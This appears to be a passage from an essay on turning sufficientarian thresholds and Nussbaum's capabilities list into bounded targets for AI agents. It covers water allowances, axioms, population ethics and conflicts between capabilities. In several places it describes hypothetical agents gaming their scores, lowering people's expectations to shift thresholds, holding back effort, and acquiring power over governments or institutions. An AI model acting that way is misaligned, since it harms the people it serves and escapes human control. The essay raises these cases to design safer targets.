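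The court ordered parliament to produce a properly reasoned calculation by the end of the year. It also required extra support for unusual recurring needs that a flat payment doesn't cover. That support might help someone like Hiebert's person with fragile skin.

The German approach is more useful for an AI target because it doesn't assume one correct level. It requires whoever sets the line to show the evidence and explain each step, which makes a careless or self-serving figure easier to detect. It doesn't guarantee a generous figure, though, since the ruling left parliament free to justify 345 euros with a better calculation.

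### A range in place of a point

Timmer (2021) points out in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* that people can agree some levels are clearly too low without agreeing on an exact line. They then need a way to handle the disputed levels. They could treat everyone at those levels as below the threshold, place the burden of proof on anyone who says such people have enough, or let officials decide.

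Cato (2024), in *Sufficientarianism and incommensurability*, turns this into a precise rule. Across a range from the lowest plausible threshold to the highest, one outcome is better than another if and only if it has fewer people below each threshold.

Suppose one person is at 9 and another is at 10,000, and a policy would leave both at 11. With a single threshold of 10, a count target favours the policy, although the second person loses 9,989 units so that the first can gain two. With a range of thresholds from 10 to 50, the policy is neither better nor worse, because it leaves no one short at a threshold of 10 but leaves two people short instead of one at any threshold above 11. If the policy left both people at 51, it would be better at every threshold in the range.

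The thresholds in the water case range from 25 to 50 litres per person per day. Suppose Johannesburg had another 350 litres a day for the five stands. It could bring the 20 people on Mazibuko's stand to 25 litres each and give the remaining 50 litres to Paki's stand, or it could bring the people on Makoatsane's and Munyai's stands to 50 litres each.

| Threshold | People below it under the first plan | People below it under the second plan |
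| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 litres | 20 | 31 |
| 42 litres | 46 | 31 |
| 50 litres | 46 | 31 |

Cato's rule does not rank the outcomes here. An AI would need instructions for such cases, and letting it choose freely would be dangerous. If the thresholds range from 10 to 50, moving one person from 60 to 30 is neither better nor worse by this rule, because she is still above the lower thresholds. Moving her from 30 to 5 is also neither better nor worse, because she was already below the higher ones. But 5 is worse than 60 at every threshold in the range, so an AI that treated the lack of a ranking as permission could make her definitely worse off in two steps.

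It would be safer for the agent to make a change only when every threshold in the range supports it, and to ask people otherwise. Cato proves that widening the range can remove verdicts but never add any, so a designer who is less sure of the line can use a wider range to leave more decisions to people.

Using a range of thresholds doesn't fix the other problems with counting how many people reach them. If the city shared its existing free water equally among all 49 people, each would get about 20 litres, and the 20 people on Mazibuko's stand would have twice as much as before. Cato's rule ranks this below the existing allocation because nobody would reach the lowest threshold, whereas a few people do now. Cato considers also taking into account how people fare below the threshold, and an AI target would need to do this.

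### What people choose in experiments

Philosophers' intuitions about thresholds may not be typical, so other people's choices are also relevant. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes experiments in which small groups of students had to agree on a principle for distributing income before they learned which income they would get. They could maximize the average income, the lowest income, the average with a floor under everyone's income, or the average with a limit on the gap between top and bottom. Most groups chose the average with a floor, and hardly any chose to maximize the lowest income. Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa (1991) ran similar experiments in Poland, and the average with a floor was again the most popular choice.

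These experiments are evidence for a floor constraint rather than a threshold target, since the groups wanted a minimum and then as much income as possible. Groups that chose a floor also had to name an amount, and they didn't all name the same one. The experiments therefore suggest that people want a minimum, but not that they see any particular amount as the natural choice. The students were also distributing income, which people can trade for other things much more easily than they can trade health or political rights.

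Vignette studies test more directly whether people treat the level of need as a threshold. In *Needs as Reference Points* (2017), Weiß, Bauer and Traub asked people to rate how just it was for the state to leave someone's need for housing unmet to various degrees. When the housing was far below the minimum for a decent life, improvements raised the ratings only a little. Improvements closer to the minimum raised them much more, and above it the ratings kept rising, but more slowly.

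People's judgements did change around the level of need, but gradually rather than sharply. A vignette that tells people how much someone needs also can't show that they would have put the line there themselves. The pattern below the line makes it risky to have an AI learn a threshold from human ratings. A score fitted to these judgements would resemble a smoothed count target, and would direct help to people just short of the minimum before those who had almost nothing.

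### Too low, too high or moving

An AI can reach a low threshold and stop, but a low threshold may not protect people well. In the water example, 400 extra litres a day would bring everyone on the five stands to 25 litres. Of the 49 people, 46 would still have less than the lower courts thought they were owed, and an AI with a target of 25 litres would have no reason to do anything more for them.

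Bringing everyone to 50 litres would take 1,500 extra litres. If the agent had only 1,000, it would use them all and still have a reason to look for more, perhaps by taking water from farms or the next town. An agent pursuing Nussbaum's whole list would be in this position everywhere, so the list may work better as a standard for judging governments than as a goal for an AI.

One compromise is to give the agent only the low line and leave the rest of what people are owed to governments and other institutions. This is probably the safer choice for a powerful agent, as long as nobody mistakes its target for a full account of justice. People could raise the line after each success, but an agent that expected this might hold back, like the Soviet factory directors. The agent would also never stop if each new line were just out of reach.

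A threshold also has to change over time. The Bundesverfassungsgericht requires parliament to update the minimum as prices and living conditions change, because a sum that was once enough can become too little. But an updated threshold depends on facts that an AI might influence. Under the German method, the minimum depends on what poor households spend. If their spending fell by a tenth and the calculation otherwise stayed the same, a benefit of 345 euros would fall to about 310. Someone who had 320 euros a month would then be above the minimum without receiving any more money. An AI could cause such a fall or do nothing to prevent it.

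Contentment would be even easier to influence, because lowering people's expectations might take an AI far less effort than improving their lives. Nussbaum relies on each political community to set the thresholds, but an AI that advises legislators or summarizes the news could also gradually persuade people to accept lower ones.

A designer could reduce this risk by fixing the line for a set period and having people revise it without the agent's involvement. The line would sometimes be out of date, but that is less dangerous than letting the agent move it. Publishing the full calculation, as the German court demands, would help outsiders notice an unjustified change. The process will be harder to keep independent if the legislators and statisticians who set the line rely on the same AI for their figures.

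## What is owed above and below the threshold

Suppose people have agreed on the thresholds and an AI has brought everyone up to them. If its target is to maximize the number of people who reach the thresholds, or to minimize how far people fall short, it now has a perfect score. It would keep that score even if most people lost half of what they had above the thresholds, or if one company came to own nearly everything beyond what the thresholds require. Critics of sufficientarianism have long objected to this indifference. Their objection applies to any AI whose score doesn't depend on what people have above a threshold, though not to every theory that includes one.

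### Two separate theses

In 2007 the philosopher Paula Casal divided sufficientarianism into two theses. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to reach the threshold. The negative thesis is that once everyone has reached it, justice requires nothing more about who gets what. Someone can accept only the positive thesis and hold, for example, that every child must have a decent school and that any money left over should be shared equally.

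American law on school funding comes close to combining the two. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani recount in *Sufficientarianism* (2022) that the US Supreme Court ruled in 1973 that states could fund schools from local taxes, even though some districts had more money per pupil than others. The court also acknowledged that an adequate education was important in every district.

Nussbaum's list needs only the positive thesis. She calls it a partial theory of justice and leaves open how to treat inequalities above the thresholds. *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism* (Timmer, 2021) supports this reading. It counts a view as sufficientarian if the view gives benefits below some threshold priority, for its own sake, over benefits above it on the same scale. Nussbaum's list does this separately for each capability. A theory of this kind can require equality above the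 threshold, the greatest total benefit, or nothing.

It is less clear how much priority Nussbaum gives the minimum. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, quotes her statement that a basic level of capability is "a necessary condition of justice" and takes it to mean that the minimum outweighs everything else. The phrase seems weaker than that, because even if a society is unjust while anyone is below the line, it doesn't follow that the society must sacrifice everything above the line to lift one more person slightly. But Nussbaum also denies that a surplus of one capability can make up for a lack of another, which brings her closer to Knight's reading.

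### The case for indifference

Harry Frankfurt accepted both theses. He thought poverty is bad because poor people have bad lives, not because they have less than the rich. In his view, if everyone had a good life, it would not matter morally that some had more. The negative thesis also appeals to liberals because it leaves people free to trade, give and compete above the threshold without having to justify the results.

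Roger Crisp defends indifference with an example about wine. Ten rich people and 10,000 super-rich people live in Beverly Hills, and we can give fine wine to one group or the other. Each recipient would gain two units of welfare. Crisp finds it absurd to favour the ten because they are slightly less rich. He concludes that priority for the worse off disappears above some level, which he sets where an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion. People below that level have absolute priority over everyone above it, and the worst off among them count for most.

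Knight thinks the example is misleading. "Rich" and "super-rich" describe money, and two people with very different fortunes may be equally happy. Readers may also suspect that neither group deserves more wine while other people are starving. Knight therefore imagines a world with only two people, who have 999 and 1,000 units of welfare, the highest levels anyone has ever had. Knight sees slightly more reason to help the person at 999, and much more reason if she is behind only because someone who has since died discriminated against her. The outcome still seems worth correcting even though nobody is left to blame or punish.

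In Casal's own objection, a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort receives a huge donation, which pays for visitors' rooms, delicious meals and the best of world cinema. The administrators arbitrarily give all of this to a few patients. That seems unfair even though everyone has enough, but the negative thesis gives no basis for calling it unfair. It also gives no basis for condemning a tax that takes more from people just above the line than from billionaires.

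These cases are persuasive against the negative thesis, and a sufficientarian can give it up. Liam Shields replaces it with a "shift thesis", on which our reasons to benefit people keep some weight above the threshold, but the rate at which that weight changes jumps at the threshold. For example, the value of giving someone another unit might fall by 1 per cent with each unit she already has below the threshold, and by 10 per cent with each unit above it. Shields leaves open whether to combine this thesis with equality, priority for the worse off or some other principle.

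Vandamme, in *Why not More Equality?*, describes Shields as agnostic about inequalities above the threshold, whereas Frankfurt is indifferent to them. An indifferent theorist thinks these inequalities are not unjust, while an agnostic one doesn't know or withholds judgement, perhaps because severe deprivation is more urgent and easier to agree on. Vandamme considers agnosticism legitimate as long as the theory claims only to be partial.

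A designer who is agnostic about life above the threshold and one who is indifferent to it might write the same score for an AI, flat above the threshold. An agent that acts on this score will treat every outcome there as equally good, although the agnostic designer never believed that. Nussbaum's silence about what happens above her thresholds is reasonable in a book, because readers can fill the gap with other principles. An agent needs an explicit instruction not to treat the gap as permission.

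### The cost of absolute priority

Knight's main objection is that many sufficientarians give the minimum too much weight. With a threshold of 100, absolute priority favours the second outcome in each of these cases:

| What is at stake | First outcome | Second outcome | Weight at which they tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the benefit | One person at 200, one at 99 | Both at 100 | 100 |
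| Number of people | Ten people at 200, one at 99 | All eleven at 100 | 1,000 |
| Responsibility | Hard workers at 200, people who burned down their own houses at 99 | Hard workers at 100, the others at 200 | None |
| Distribution above the line | Three people at 200, 200 and 99 | The same people at 300, 100 and 100 | None |

Knight finds all four verdicts implausible and proposes giving benefits below the line extra weight instead of absolute priority. The last column shows how large that weight can be if each unit above the line counts as 1. In the first case, one person loses 100 units above the line so that another gains one unit below it. Any weight above 100 therefore gives the same verdict as absolute priority, and Knight uses 101 as the example.

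In the last two cases, the second outcome ranks higher at any weight, because the gains and losses above the line cancel out. To avoid these verdicts, a theory must also take account of responsibility, or of how benefits are distributed above the line. Knight accepts this and suggests balancing four aims: enough for everyone, a higher total, help for the worse off, and sensitivity to people's choices. Such a theory needs several weights, each of which must be defended. Absolute priority avoids the need to choose and defend these weights, which is part of its appeal.

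Crisp partly answers this by giving absolute priority only to benefits that aren't trivial, so the step from 99 to 100 might not count. Knight replies that a tiny increase in the size of a benefit could then take it from almost no weight to more weight than any benefit above the line. Continuity is the requirement that rules out such jumps. Cato and Chung, in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, suggest thinking of it as a formal version of Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike.

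The dispute over small benefits to many people is harder to resolve. Crisp and others worry that if we add benefits up, minor pleasures for millions could outweigh one person's agony. In a well-known example, a worker in a transmitter room is suffering electric shocks, and we can stop them only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup final. Most people would interrupt it. Knight replies with the example of an airport that could either repair a shabby terminal safely or replace it. A new terminal would give ten million passengers shorter queues and nicer surroundings each year, but building it would probably cause a handful of serious injuries. Knight thinks building it would be justified.

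An AI that gave absolute priority to the minimum would have to reject the new terminal and nearly every other project that carries a small risk of serious injury. It might also never pursue anything above the minimum, because it could always make the minimum slightly more secure. A designer who wants the AI to care about anything else must give the minimum a finite weight or decide in advance how secure it needs to be.

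Segall, in *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, asks the more basic question of why it is valuable to raise someone above a threshold. The value can't lie in the giver's compassion, because sufficientarians also welcome it when a poor man finds gold by accident. It can't lie in a larger benefit to the recipient either, because sufficientarians would rather give a spoonful of caviar to a hungry person than to a wealthy gourmet, even if both would enjoy it equally.

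Two medical cases show how a threshold can conflict with a person's own interests. In both, the threshold is 20 and each gamble has two equally likely outcomes. Agnes can choose a treatment that leaves her at 10 or 11, or one that leaves her at 0 or 21. Both average 10.5, so she has no particular reason to choose the second, but a target that counts people above the threshold requires it. Bob can have 21 for certain, or a gamble between 19 and 30 that averages 24.5. Giving absolute priority to benefits below the threshold rules out the gamble, although Segall thinks it is plausibly better for Bob. Segall then looks for a value that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, such as fairness or desert, and finds none that explains the threshold.

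Segall limits this argument to views about which outcomes are better overall. It doesn't apply to Nussbaum's list, which is a theory of what we owe each other and is restricted to capabilities. But this defence is weaker if the list is turned into a score for an AI, because a score ranks outcomes. An AI choosing Bob's health insurance by a shortfall target would always take the certain 21, whatever Bob thought about risk. The designer can still say that the score covers only capabilities, but then must not use it to decide what is best for Bob.

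### Which assumptions lead to which rule

Economists have studied these positions by listing simple principles, called axioms, and proving which rankings satisfy them. This helps a designer see which principle to give up in order to avoid an unwelcome result.

The number of people who reach the threshold can improve when resources are taken from the worst off to lift others to it, which is known as excessive upward transfer. A target based on this count sets no limit on the losses. With a threshold of 100, moving one person from 99 to 100 raises the count even if a million others fall from 90 to 0.

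Alcantud and colleagues prove that four axioms together single out the counting rule:

- **Monotonicity**: if everyone has at least as much, the outcome is at least as good.
- **Separability**: people who are equally well off in both outcomes don't affect the comparison.
- **Prioritarian threshold**: there is a level such that having everyone at it is better than having one person below it and all the others at any equal level, however high.
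- **Absolute individual improvement**: if one outcome is better than another, it stays at least as good when one person in it rises to the top of the scale, whatever happens to that person in the other outcome.

The last axiom produces the indifference above the threshold. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 80, the threshold is 40, and two people are both at 40. This is better than having them at 80 and 20, since nobody is below the threshold. If the second person is then raised to 80 in both outcomes, absolute individual improvement requires 40 and 80 to be at least as good as 80 and 80, and monotonicity requires the reverse. The two outcomes therefore tie, even though the first person is at the top of the scale in one and only at the threshold in the other.

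The axiom of absolute individual improvement is easy to reject, though it sounds harmless. A utilitarian prefers two people at 70 and 30 to the same people at 40 and 50, because the total is higher. If the first person will be at 80 either way, the utilitarian switches to the second option, because the second person is better off at 50 than at 30. The axiom forbids that switch. A designer who wants losses above the threshold to count can drop this axiom and keep the other three.

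In a second proof, Alcantud and colleagues replace absolute individual improvement and monotonicity with a liberal principle of noninterference. Suppose society prefers one outcome to another, and then one person's level rises in both outcomes, or falls in both, while everyone else's stays the same. If she is still better off in the outcome society preferred, society must not switch to preferring the other. The principle is meant to protect individuals from interference in matters that concern only them.

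Noninterference also makes it difficult to rank outcomes above the threshold. The designer might want to break ties there by ranking an outcome higher whenever everyone gains. But an earlier theorem of Mariotti and Veneziani shows that no complete and consistent ranking can do this while respecting noninterference, unless it always follows one person's interests. The designer has to give up one of these properties, for example by leaving some outcomes unranked.

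Chambers and Ye derive the counting rule, including the set of people with enough, from axioms that don't mention a threshold. Basili and colleagues similarly derive the pass-or-fail judgement about each person from three axioms: higher capabilities never lower a person's grade, one person's grade doesn't depend on what others have, and the same standard applies to everyone. The standard may allow several combinations, such as a lot of education with fair health or the reverse, which is looser than Nussbaum's requirement that people meet every minimum.

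The first two of these axioms explain why a pass-or-fail judgement can't reflect concentrated power. Nobody can fail by having too much, and one person's fortune can't by itself make another person fail. Some inequalities push people below a minimum, for example when rich families bid up the price of a good education. But as Knight observes, this answers the objection only if every inequality above the threshold has such an effect, which is hard to believe.

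*Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) studies rankings that also take into account how people fare above the threshold. These rankings first compare how people fare below the threshold, then break ties by comparing a sum for the people at or above it. Absolute priority produces the first step. The second is needed for strong Pareto, the principle that an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses. A goal that an agent can finish violates strong Pareto whenever someone could still gain without anyone losing, so a designer can't combine such a goal with strong Pareto.

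Below the threshold, a ranking can combine a measure of shortfall with a fixed penalty for each person who falls short. Suppose the threshold is 10, two people are at 8 and 10, and a transfer would put both at 9. If the ranking uses only squared shortfalls, the total falls from 4 to 2, so the transfer is an improvement. If it adds a penalty of 5 for each person below the threshold, the total rises from 9 to 12 and the transfer is rejected. As the penalty grows, the ranking gets closer to a simple count of people below the threshold. A designer who wants to avoid upward transfers should therefore keep the penalty small or leave it out.

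The rankings also compare outcomes with different numbers of people, using a critical level at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Bossert and colleagues prove that the critical level can't be below the threshold. Suppose the threshold were 10 and the critical level 8. Adding someone at 9 to a group below the threshold would then be an improvement. Under absolute priority, that improvement would outweigh anything above the threshold, so the world would rank as better with her at 9 than at 12. This contradicts strong Pareto, because she would be worse off at 9 and nobody would be better off.

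In these rankings, every additional person below the threshold makes the world worse, even if she is glad to be alive. An AI that used such a ranking might discourage births in poor regions. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a life at 0 is as good as having no experiences. If shortfalls are squared, five new people at 5 add 125 to the total shortfall, while one new person at −1 adds 121. The AI would therefore choose to add one life that is worse than nothing over five that are worth living. Bossert and colleagues find that their rankings avoid results like this only if the threshold is at 0, far below anything Nussbaum would accept.

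### After every minimum is met

Shields and Knight make sufficientarianism more plausible as a theory of justice by letting gains above the threshold count. But an AI that followed their theories would always have something left to improve, which is in tension with using thresholds to give it a bounded target.

Suppose an AI has met a threshold of 10 for three people, who now stand at 12, 20 and 40. It could bring about any of these outcomes:

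| Outcome | Levels | Total shortfall | Total level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 12, 20, 40 | 0 | 72 |
| Shared gain | 16, 26, 45 | 0 | 87 |
| General loss | 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Concentration | 10, 10, 80 | 0 | 100 |

The simplest instruction is to do nothing more than keep the minimums in place. The AI couldn't just switch itself off if people depended on it for clean water, because they would soon fall below the threshold. Under this instruction, the AI's own choices would not cause the general loss or the concentration, but everyone would miss the shared gain. If the threshold for a normal life is 80, that gain might include a cure for a disease that kills people at 90. Missing it is a real loss, but people can still pursue the gain themselves or change the instruction later.

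Letting the agent choose freely among acceptable outcomes is much worse. An agent that picked at random from the table would leave the first two people at the bare minimum half the time. The danger grows as people get better off, because they have more to lose. If life expectancy is 85 and the threshold is 70, the agent could shorten the lives of a million people by 15 years each and still have a perfect score. It might also favour whichever acceptable outcome was easiest to reach or gave it the most control, rather than choosing at random.

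Renewed preference maximization would avoid the general loss but risk concentration. If the levels in the table measure how well each person's preferences are satisfied, the AI chooses concentration, because 100 is the highest total. Giving more weight to the worse off doesn't always prevent this. If the AI adds up the square roots of the levels, as Knight suggests a weighted theory might, it chooses the shared gain. But if concentration would bring the third person to 100 instead of 80, it chooses concentration again.

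These figures also assume that the AI measures preferences correctly. In the earlier example, where ten of 1,000 options had enormous errors, an agent that maximized the flawed score gained nothing on average. A floor would limit how much people could lose, provided that the AI measured the minimums accurately, but it would exclude only the options that visibly pushed someone below those minimums. Among the rest, the AI would still search for the highest score and would tend to find the largest errors.

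An agent close to the top of a bounded score has little incentive to seize power, but that incentive would also return if the agent began maximizing again above the thresholds. A score that levels off would weaken the incentive but not remove it, as long as every gain still added something. Renewed maximization therefore removes much of the safety that the thresholds provided, at a point when the agent has already proved capable enough to meet every minimum in the world.

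Deference to people's own choices seems the best of the four. The AI would keep the minimums secure and otherwise help with what people asked for, within limits. This fits Nussbaum's view that governments should secure capabilities and leave people to decide how to use them. It would also let Bob take his gamble. But the AI must not aim to fulfil as many requests as possible, because it would then be a maximizer again and could raise its total by encouraging people to make easy requests.

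Requests that affect other people are harder. If the AI acted only when all three people in the table agreed, it could bring about the shared gain without a complete ranking of outcomes. But the person at 40 could then veto every tax. If a majority were enough, two people could vote to take everything above the minimum from the third. Societies settle such disputes through parliaments and courts, and the AI should leave the decisions to them. People would be able to take part in politics if the AI had met Nussbaum's minimums. London and Heidari's second condition, that people must keep a life at least as good by their own values, would add some protection against large losses that the AI itself might cause.

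If a company used another AI to buy up most of a country's land and newspapers, everyone might remain above every minimum. A deferential AI that only answered requests would do nothing about it, and governments might act too late. A designer could add a ceiling on how much any one owner may control, much as the Doughnut sets ceilings on pollution. But a powerful AI that enforced such a ceiling on its own initiative would also be concentrating power, so it is safer to use the ceiling to limit what the AI may help people do.

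## When capabilities conflict

Questions about what to do above the thresholds arise only once everyone has reached them. Until then, an agent may be able to secure one capability only by leaving another below its threshold, and Nussbaum's list contains no rule for choosing between them.

### Tragic choices

Nussbaum denies that one capability can replace another, so she thinks a society that can't provide two of them at once wrongs someone whatever it does, which makes the choice tragic. Poor parents in Gujarat, for example, may keep their children out of school because the family can't survive without the children's wages. An economist would ask how much schooling to give up for how much income. Nussbaum thinks this leaves something out, because missing school is a kind of loss that nobody would have to bear in a fully just society.

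Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes the obvious question of what to do from the tragic question of whether any option is free from serious wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question but often hides the tragic one. Asking the tragic question helps people think about how to prevent situations where every option involves serious wrongdoing. The Indian state of Kerala prevented one by offering flexible school hours and a midday meal worth more than the wages children lost by attending. According to Nussbaum, the programme almost eliminated illiteracy there, and India's Supreme Court later made the meal mandatory in all government schools.

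A tragic choice can still have a best option. In Aeschylus's play *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles can save his city only by killing his brother. Nussbaum considers the killing a horrible wrong, but thinks the destruction of the city would be clearly worse. An agent could therefore rank its options without treating the best one as harmless.

Instructing an AI to change the conditions that force tragic choices is risky. Kerala changed school hours and meals through its government, but a powerful agent might decide that the government was the obstacle, and it would then have a reason to acquire the power to remove it. It would be safer for the agent to propose changes and let people carry them out.

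### Sixteen units for two minimums

Suppose a person needs 10 units of health and 10 of education, and an agent has 16 units to divide between them.

| Health and education | Minimums reached | Total shortfall | Sum of squared shortfalls | Smallest margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 and 8 | 0 | 4 | 8 | −2 |
| 10 and 6 | 1 | 4 | 16 | −4 |
| 6 and 10 | 1 | 4 | 16 | −4 |

If the agent maximizes the number of minimums it meets, it meets one of them, and which one makes no difference. If it minimizes the total shortfall, all three options tie. If it maximizes the smallest margin or minimizes the squared shortfalls, it divides the units evenly.

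The list requires 10 of each capability, which no option provides, so it doesn't favour any of these rules. The claim that capabilities can't replace each other doesn't favour any of them either. It implies that the person is still owed four units of education at 10 and 6, and two units of each capability at 8 and 8, but it doesn't determine which shortfall is worse.

The better choice depends partly on what the units do. If the health units are doses of an antibiotic, eight out of ten may leave her ill, so completing the course makes sense. If they are meals, falling slightly short on both food and schooling may be better than falling far short on one.

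When both capabilities belong to the same person, the agent could also ask her which to put first. Nussbaum gives practical reason a special place on her list of capabilities because it lets people choose and order their other functionings. Asking works less well when parents choose for a child, and it can't settle the conflict when one person needs health care and another needs schooling.

Stein shows that conflicts also arise within a single capability. In his example, four people will die before the end of a normal lifespan unless we help them, and we can help only A, only B, or both C and D.

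| Whom we help | Years short without help | Years short with help | Total years gained | People who reach a normal lifespan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| C and D | 2 each | 0 each | 4 | 2 |

Helping A adds the most years and most reduces both the total shortfall and the sum of squared shortfalls. A rule that puts the worst-off person first favours B, and a count target favours C and D. Stein complains that Nussbaum's theory gives no guidance here. Nussbaum has written that when a nation can't secure every minimum, what to do next is a practical question, not one of justice. Stein replies that who receives a scarce organ is surely a question of justice.

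Nussbaum expects good policy to remove most conflicts between capabilities. Stein argues that such conflicts will never end, because some people in every country will die early however much anyone spends. Kerala's experience supports Nussbaum's view on schooling and wages, but Stein seems right about medicine, where no policy could give everyone a normal lifespan.

Stein also finds an unstated rule in Nussbaum's recommendations. Nussbaum supports expensive special education for disabled children in rich countries, but calls for universal primary schooling in poor ones. In a poor country, the money for one child's assistant might otherwise pay a teacher for thirty children. Stein infers that Nussbaum gives considerable weight to how much people benefit. An AI given only Nussbaum's list of capabilities would have no such rule unless its designer added one.

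### Spending without limit

The agent also needs to know how many resources to devote to a minimum before turning to anything else. Critics such as Richard Arneson think giving the minimum absolute priority takes too many. Stein describes people who can always improve a little but will never reach the threshold, so helping them could use up resources without limit. The economist Kenneth Arrow warned of medical procedures that keep people barely alive but are so expensive that they would reduce everyone else to poverty.

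Suppose a patient's capability level is 2 and the threshold is 10. The first £1 million of treatment raises her level by half a unit, and each further million adds half as much as the one before, so she will never get past 3. The twentieth million adds about a millionth of a unit.

An agent that puts the worst off first would spend all its money on her before helping anyone better off. An agent that minimizes the total shortfall would fund cheaper improvements first, then spend everything left on her, because nothing above the thresholds adds to its score. An agent with a count target would spend nothing on her unless some treatment had a chance of bringing her to 10. If there were even a one in a billion chance, it would spend on her any money that couldn't raise the count elsewhere.

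A finite weight, like the one Knight recommends, would stop the spending. If a unit below the threshold counts 100 times as much as a unit above it, and £1 million can always provide one unit above it, the agent would pay for the first £6 million of treatment and no more. A designer could instead lower the patient's threshold until the cost seemed reasonable, but Stein points out that this indirectly reintroduces the comparison of costs and benefits.

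Uncertainty creates the same problem. Suppose a designer avoids weighing capabilities by ranking them, with life first. If going to school carries a one in ten million risk of a fatal accident, and staying at home carries none, the agent would close the schools, because no amount of education could outweigh the risk.

Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* addresses a related problem, in which an agent with a bounded goal keeps trying to make its success more certain. It suggests that the agent could round its estimated chance of success to a fixed number of digits. If the agent rounded risks in the same way, it could ignore the danger of the journey to school. But if it made ten billion decisions that each carried a one in ten million risk of killing someone, about a thousand people would die without those risks ever affecting its choices. A yearly limit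 on total risk would prevent this, but the agent would then have to divide the allowance between schools, roads and hospitals, which means comparing their benefits after all.

### Disadvantages that spread

Some conflicts are easier to resolve when we look at how one capability affects the others. Nussbaum draws on Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit's ideas of a corrosive disadvantage, which does particular damage in other areas of life, and a fertile functioning, which helps to secure other capabilities. She illustrates both with Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat whose husband abused her. The violence harmed her health, her emotions and her relationships. A loan later allowed her to stay away from him, earn a living and take part in politics.

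These effects can determine which split is better in the 16-unit example without assigning a value to health or education. Suppose that someone with a full education gains one unit of health a year because she can find safer work. If she starts with 6 units of health and 10 of education, she meets both minimums after four years. If she starts with 8 of each, neither changes. Suppose instead that anyone with less than 7 units of health loses a unit of education each year because illness keeps her out of class. Someone with 8 of each then keeps what she has, while someone with 6 units of health and 10 of education becomes worse off every year.

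Nussbaum thinks the best way to prepare for a future without tragic choices is often to concentrate scarce resources on an especially fertile capability. However, someone who needs medicine now may not live long enough to benefit from a school. Nussbaum also observes that different capabilities are fertile in different places, so the agent would have to predict which ones are fertile in each community.

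A powerful agent could justify nearly any deprivation today by predicting a large enough benefit in twenty years. It might even conclude that its own control over institutions was the most fertile investment. A designer could require the predicted benefits to appear within a year or two, though this would rule out some good long-term investments.

### Different demands for different capabilities

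Nielsen and Axelsen, in *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, divide capabilities into groups according to whether having enough depends on what other people have.

| Group | Examples | What counts as enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biological and physical needs | Food, water, health, shelter | A decent level, whatever others have |
| Interests of a person as an agent | Education, critical thinking, skills | A reasonable level, though its usefulness partly depends on what others have |
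| Interests of a person as a social being | Voting, free association, social status | A more or less equal share |

Education belongs to the middle group because a qualification is less useful for finding a job when many other applicants have a better one. Social status belongs to the last group because giving some people higher status marks the others as inferior.

This grouping rules out some ways of dividing resources. A person who gets eight of the ten units of food they need has most of the minimum, but giving them eight-tenths of a vote would be an insult, like the half a vote in Nussbaum's example. The agent should therefore treat equal political rights as a condition on its plans instead of adding them to a total.

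The groups of capabilities also affect each other. Nielsen and Axelsen cite research by Michael Marmot showing that people's status and autonomy influence their risk of heart disease and cancer. Life expectancy rises by a year and a half for every mile along the subway route from central Washington to the suburbs of Montgomery County. An agent that treated health and equal status as competing for the same budget might miss that greater equality could improve health.

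The grouping doesn't establish which capability comes first when an agent can't provide enough of both. Nielsen and Axelsen accept that policymakers may be unsure how to set priorities, but argue that a single scale would only hide how complex human lives are. That is a reasonable defence of a theory of justice, but an agent with 16 units still has to decide how to divide them between the two capabilities.

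### Weights that people agree on

A parliament could decide how much a shortfall in each capability counts, much as UNDP publishes the weights in its poverty index. This would fit Nussbaum's approach, which leaves the final weights to each country's politics. The effect of the weights depends heavily on the rule that uses them.

Suppose parliament decides that a shortfall in health counts 10 per cent more than one in education. An agent that minimizes the weighted total of the shortfalls will give the person 10 units of health and 6 of education. If education counted 10 per cent more, it would do the reverse. A small change in the weights, which lobbying or a careless survey could easily produce, moves four units from one capability to the other. If the agent squares the shortfalls before weighting them, the same weights lead to about 8.1 units of the favoured capability and 7.9 of the other.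 Squaring is therefore safer when people are unsure of the weights.

Using weights to choose between bad options doesn't imply that a person left below a minimum has nothing to complain about, so it seems compatible with Nussbaum's view that one capability can't make up for another. The agent could keep a separate record of every minimum it failed to provide, so that people know where to look for a solution like Kerala's.

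### Leaving the decision to people

An agent could also report a conflict and let people decide. Eckersley argues that an AI making high-stakes decisions should keep explicit uncertainty about its objective, and should sometimes ask for help. The argument draws on impossibility theorems in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Each theorem shows that no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy a set of principles that most people find attractive. A theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius works roughly like this:

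1. Start with a population of people who have excellent lives.
2. Make them slightly happier and add a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't make the outcome worse.
3. Compare this with an equal population of the same size, in which everyone is slightly better off than the people in the added group. If that group is large enough, the equal population is at least as good.
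4. Make everyone in the equal population slightly happier, so that their lives are still barely worth living. This is an improvement.
5. Yet a population with excellent lives can be at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

The population in step 4 is therefore better than the one in step 1, while step 5 implies that it isn't.

Eckersley proposes letting the agent be unsure. It might treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable. At least two comparisons in the loop must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would determine it. Alternatively, the agent can assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four principles in steps 2 to 5, so the four probabilities of violation add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more.

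Conflicts between capabilities don't have to lead to such a contradiction. Total shortfall, for example, gives a consistent ranking of every division of the 16 units. A contradiction appears only if the designer requires rules that conflict, such as reaching as many minimums as possible and also making the smallest margin as large as possible. Eckersley expects similar theorems for goods such as freedom, knowledge and fairness, but the theorems about populations don't prove that these exist. The better reason for uncertainty about a list of capabilities is that thoughtful people disagree about which rule is right.

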